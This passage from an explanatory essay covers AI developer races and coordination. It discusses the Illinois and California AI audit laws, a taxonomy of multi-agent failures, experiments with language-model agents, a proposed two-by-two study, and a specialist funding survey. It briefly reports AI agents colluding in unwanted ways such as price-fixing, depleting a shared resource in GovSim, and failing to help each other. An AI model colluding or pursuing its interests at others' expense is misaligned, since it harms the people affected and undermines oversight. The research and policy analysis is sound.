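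According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its plan. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

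The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law.

These penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6%. Suppose the company could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, and an auditor would have an 80% chance of noticing. Even if it were always fined the maximum when caught, it would expect to lose only $2.4 million. But if a bad report would also cost it $40 million in contracts, its expected loss would be $34.4 million, and it would do better to run the test. The published report may therefore deter the company more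 than the fine does.

The audits will also give rivals some evidence about each other's habits. They will be much less useful for checking a pause, because a 60-day pause could end long before the next annual report. Developers write their own plans, so a company can pass its audit by promising very little, although anyone will be able to read the plan and see that.

Auditors have incentives too, and one that depends on a developer for future business may hesitate to criticise it. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on audit quality. Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to the news site CIO Dive.

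The registry law is meant to set minimum standards for audits under other state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A March 2026 version barred auditors from having conflicts of interest or disclosing information without permission, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The conflict-of-interest rule gives auditors less reason to please a developer, and the disclosure rule makes it safer for a developer to give them access.

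Federal legislation had stalled by then, and the legal news service MLex (2026) expected other states to pass similar laws the following year. If they do, developers may face several sets of audit rules. Common standards across states would make a company's audit results easier for its rivals to interpret.

### What different tests can reveal

To measure the effect of incentives, researchers can put AI agents in situations where breaking a promise benefits them, or look at what companies do when a rival gets ahead. To measure the effect of coordination tools, they can keep the payoffs the same, give some groups a tool, and compare them with groups that don't have it.

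*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap, where another outcome would have been better for at least one agent and worse for none. The third category, collusion, is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing.

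To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In the experiment, the American rules told drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and the Indian rules told them to move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Neither model gained by blocking the road, so a shared rule could have solved the problem.

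Their examples of conflict include GovSim, in which agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but the fish die out if the agents together catch too many. Researchers tested 15 language models, and the best kept the resource alive only 54% of the time. Newer models might do better in both experiments. The driving test, for example, used versions of GPT-3.5.

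Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and predicting what others will do. Conflict could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing their own interests at others' expense. If they are right, researchers should concentrate on incentives, since general progress in AI will reduce much of the miscoordination. But progress may improve coordination less than they expect. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 completed far fewer tasks than the less capable o3-mini, although neither had anything to gain by withholding help.

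The distinction between miscoordination and conflict differs from the one between missing tools and bad incentives. Hammond and colleagues mostly reserve "miscoordination" for agents that rank every outcome the same way. In a stag hunt, a developer that is careful alone gets 0 while its rival gets 3, so the two rank the outcomes differently. A failure there would normally count as conflict, even though better information could fix it. Anyone who treated every conflict as an incentive problem would therefore overestimate how often incentives are to blame.

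### A two-by-two study

Studies would be more informative if they changed both the payoffs and the tools. A test that changes only the payoffs can't show how much a tool would have helped. Changing only the tools leaves open whether they would work when participants gain by cheating.

Suppose researchers recruit 400 pairs of people and ask each person to run an imaginary AI developer. Half of the pairs play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and the other half play the stag hunt. Incentives are aligned in the stag hunt in that neither player gains by betraying a careful partner.

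In each game, the researchers give half the pairs a coordination tool. These players can talk before they choose, and an auditor tells each player what the other plans to do. The auditor is right nine times in ten. It can't fine anyone or make a promise binding, because that would change the incentives as well. The researchers count how many pairs are careful in each of the four groups of 100.

Here are four results they might get:

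| What limits cooperation | Neither | Tool only | Aligned incentives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly incentives | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Mainly missing tools | 20% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Either remedy is enough | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Both remedies are necessary | 20% | 25% | 30% | 90% |

The first result would support people who blame incentives, and the second those who blame missing tools. The third would suggest choosing whichever remedy is cheaper. In the fourth, on average, aligning incentives raises cooperation by 37.5 percentage points and the tool raises it by 32.5, but these averages are misleading because neither remedy raises cooperation much without the other.

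With 100 pairs in each group, the margin of error on a difference between 30% and 80% would be about 12 percentage points, small enough to tell the first two results apart.

If the players cared only about their points, the tool shouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. The second or third result would therefore mean that they also cared about something else, such as keeping their word. That would strengthen the case for building tools, provided that executives and officials feel the same way when much more is at stake.

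The study's greatest weakness is that the researchers choose how tempting it is to cheat. If a lone fast developer earned 40 points instead of 4, incentives would probably look much more important. The researchers should therefore repeat the study with several levels of temptation and with better and worse auditors. They should also include people who work for AI companies and governments, as well as AI agents if companies plan to let agents negotiate for them.

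The two main experiments with AI agents in 2026 each covered only part of this design. Yadav and colleagues tested a protocol in a game where agents lost nothing by helping. *CoopEval* used games where agents could gain by defecting, but its mechanisms changed the consequences of defecting, so it can't show what information alone would have achieved.

Researchers can't assign laws to companies at random, and Illinois will start publishing audits under a law that already has penalties. If another state published audits for a year before imposing fines, researchers could see the effect of publication alone, but the evidence would still be weak because there are so few large developers.

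### What specialists would fund

O'Brien and colleagues asked their specialists how important each research area was for preventing severe harm, and how much progress an extra $10 million could bring in two years. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They multiplied the two average scores, each out of 5, to rank the areas:

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Expected progress |
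|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how AI agents interact | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Incentives between agents and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Mechanism design and communication among many agents | 64 | 2.80 | 3.50 |

The last three areas make up the survey's category for cooperative AI and mechanism design. The specialists thought $10 million could bring reasonable progress in them but doubted it would prevent much severe harm.

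Only four or five people rated each of these three areas. If one person had rated the importance of incentives between agents two points higher, that area would have risen from 56th to 44th. Auditing tools received too few ratings to appear in the ranking. The survey also left out policy research and ended in March 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The ranking doesn't clearly favour either diagnosis, because the low-ranked areas include work on both incentives and communication. But it suggests that these specialists would rather measure how agents behave together than design new rules for them. The two-by-two study would suit that preference.

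### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The payoff tables can show the effect of choosing the wrong remedy. Suppose a law with good inspectors lowers each developer's payoff by 1 and makes both careful in either game. Suppose also that a trusted auditor with no power to punish lowers each payoff by just 0.2, but makes the developers careful only in the stag hunt.

| Remedy | Each developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Each developer's payoff in the stag hunt |
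|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Auditor | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Law | 2 | 3 |

Passing the law when an auditor would have been enough lowers each developer's payoff by 0.8, while relying on the auditor when only a law would work lowers it by 1.2. With these numbers, the law is the better choice if the chance that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma is more than 40%. A more burdensome law would raise that threshold.

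The table leaves out the effects on everyone else. An unnecessary law could delay useful products, burden small companies and give officials powers that they are reluctant to give up. Relying unnecessarily on talks and audits could waste years while models become more dangerous. It could also make the race worse, since closely matched rivals may cut back on safety when they learn how close they are. Unlike a catastrophe, a bad law is reversible, because a government can repeal it.

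Trying the auditor first would reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis. If each developer can see that the other is waiting and they still race, the government will know that it needs a law. But a developer loses 1.2 in each round of that experiment if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and there may not be many rounds left if AI is advancing quickly. The government could save time by drafting the law while the auditor is at work.
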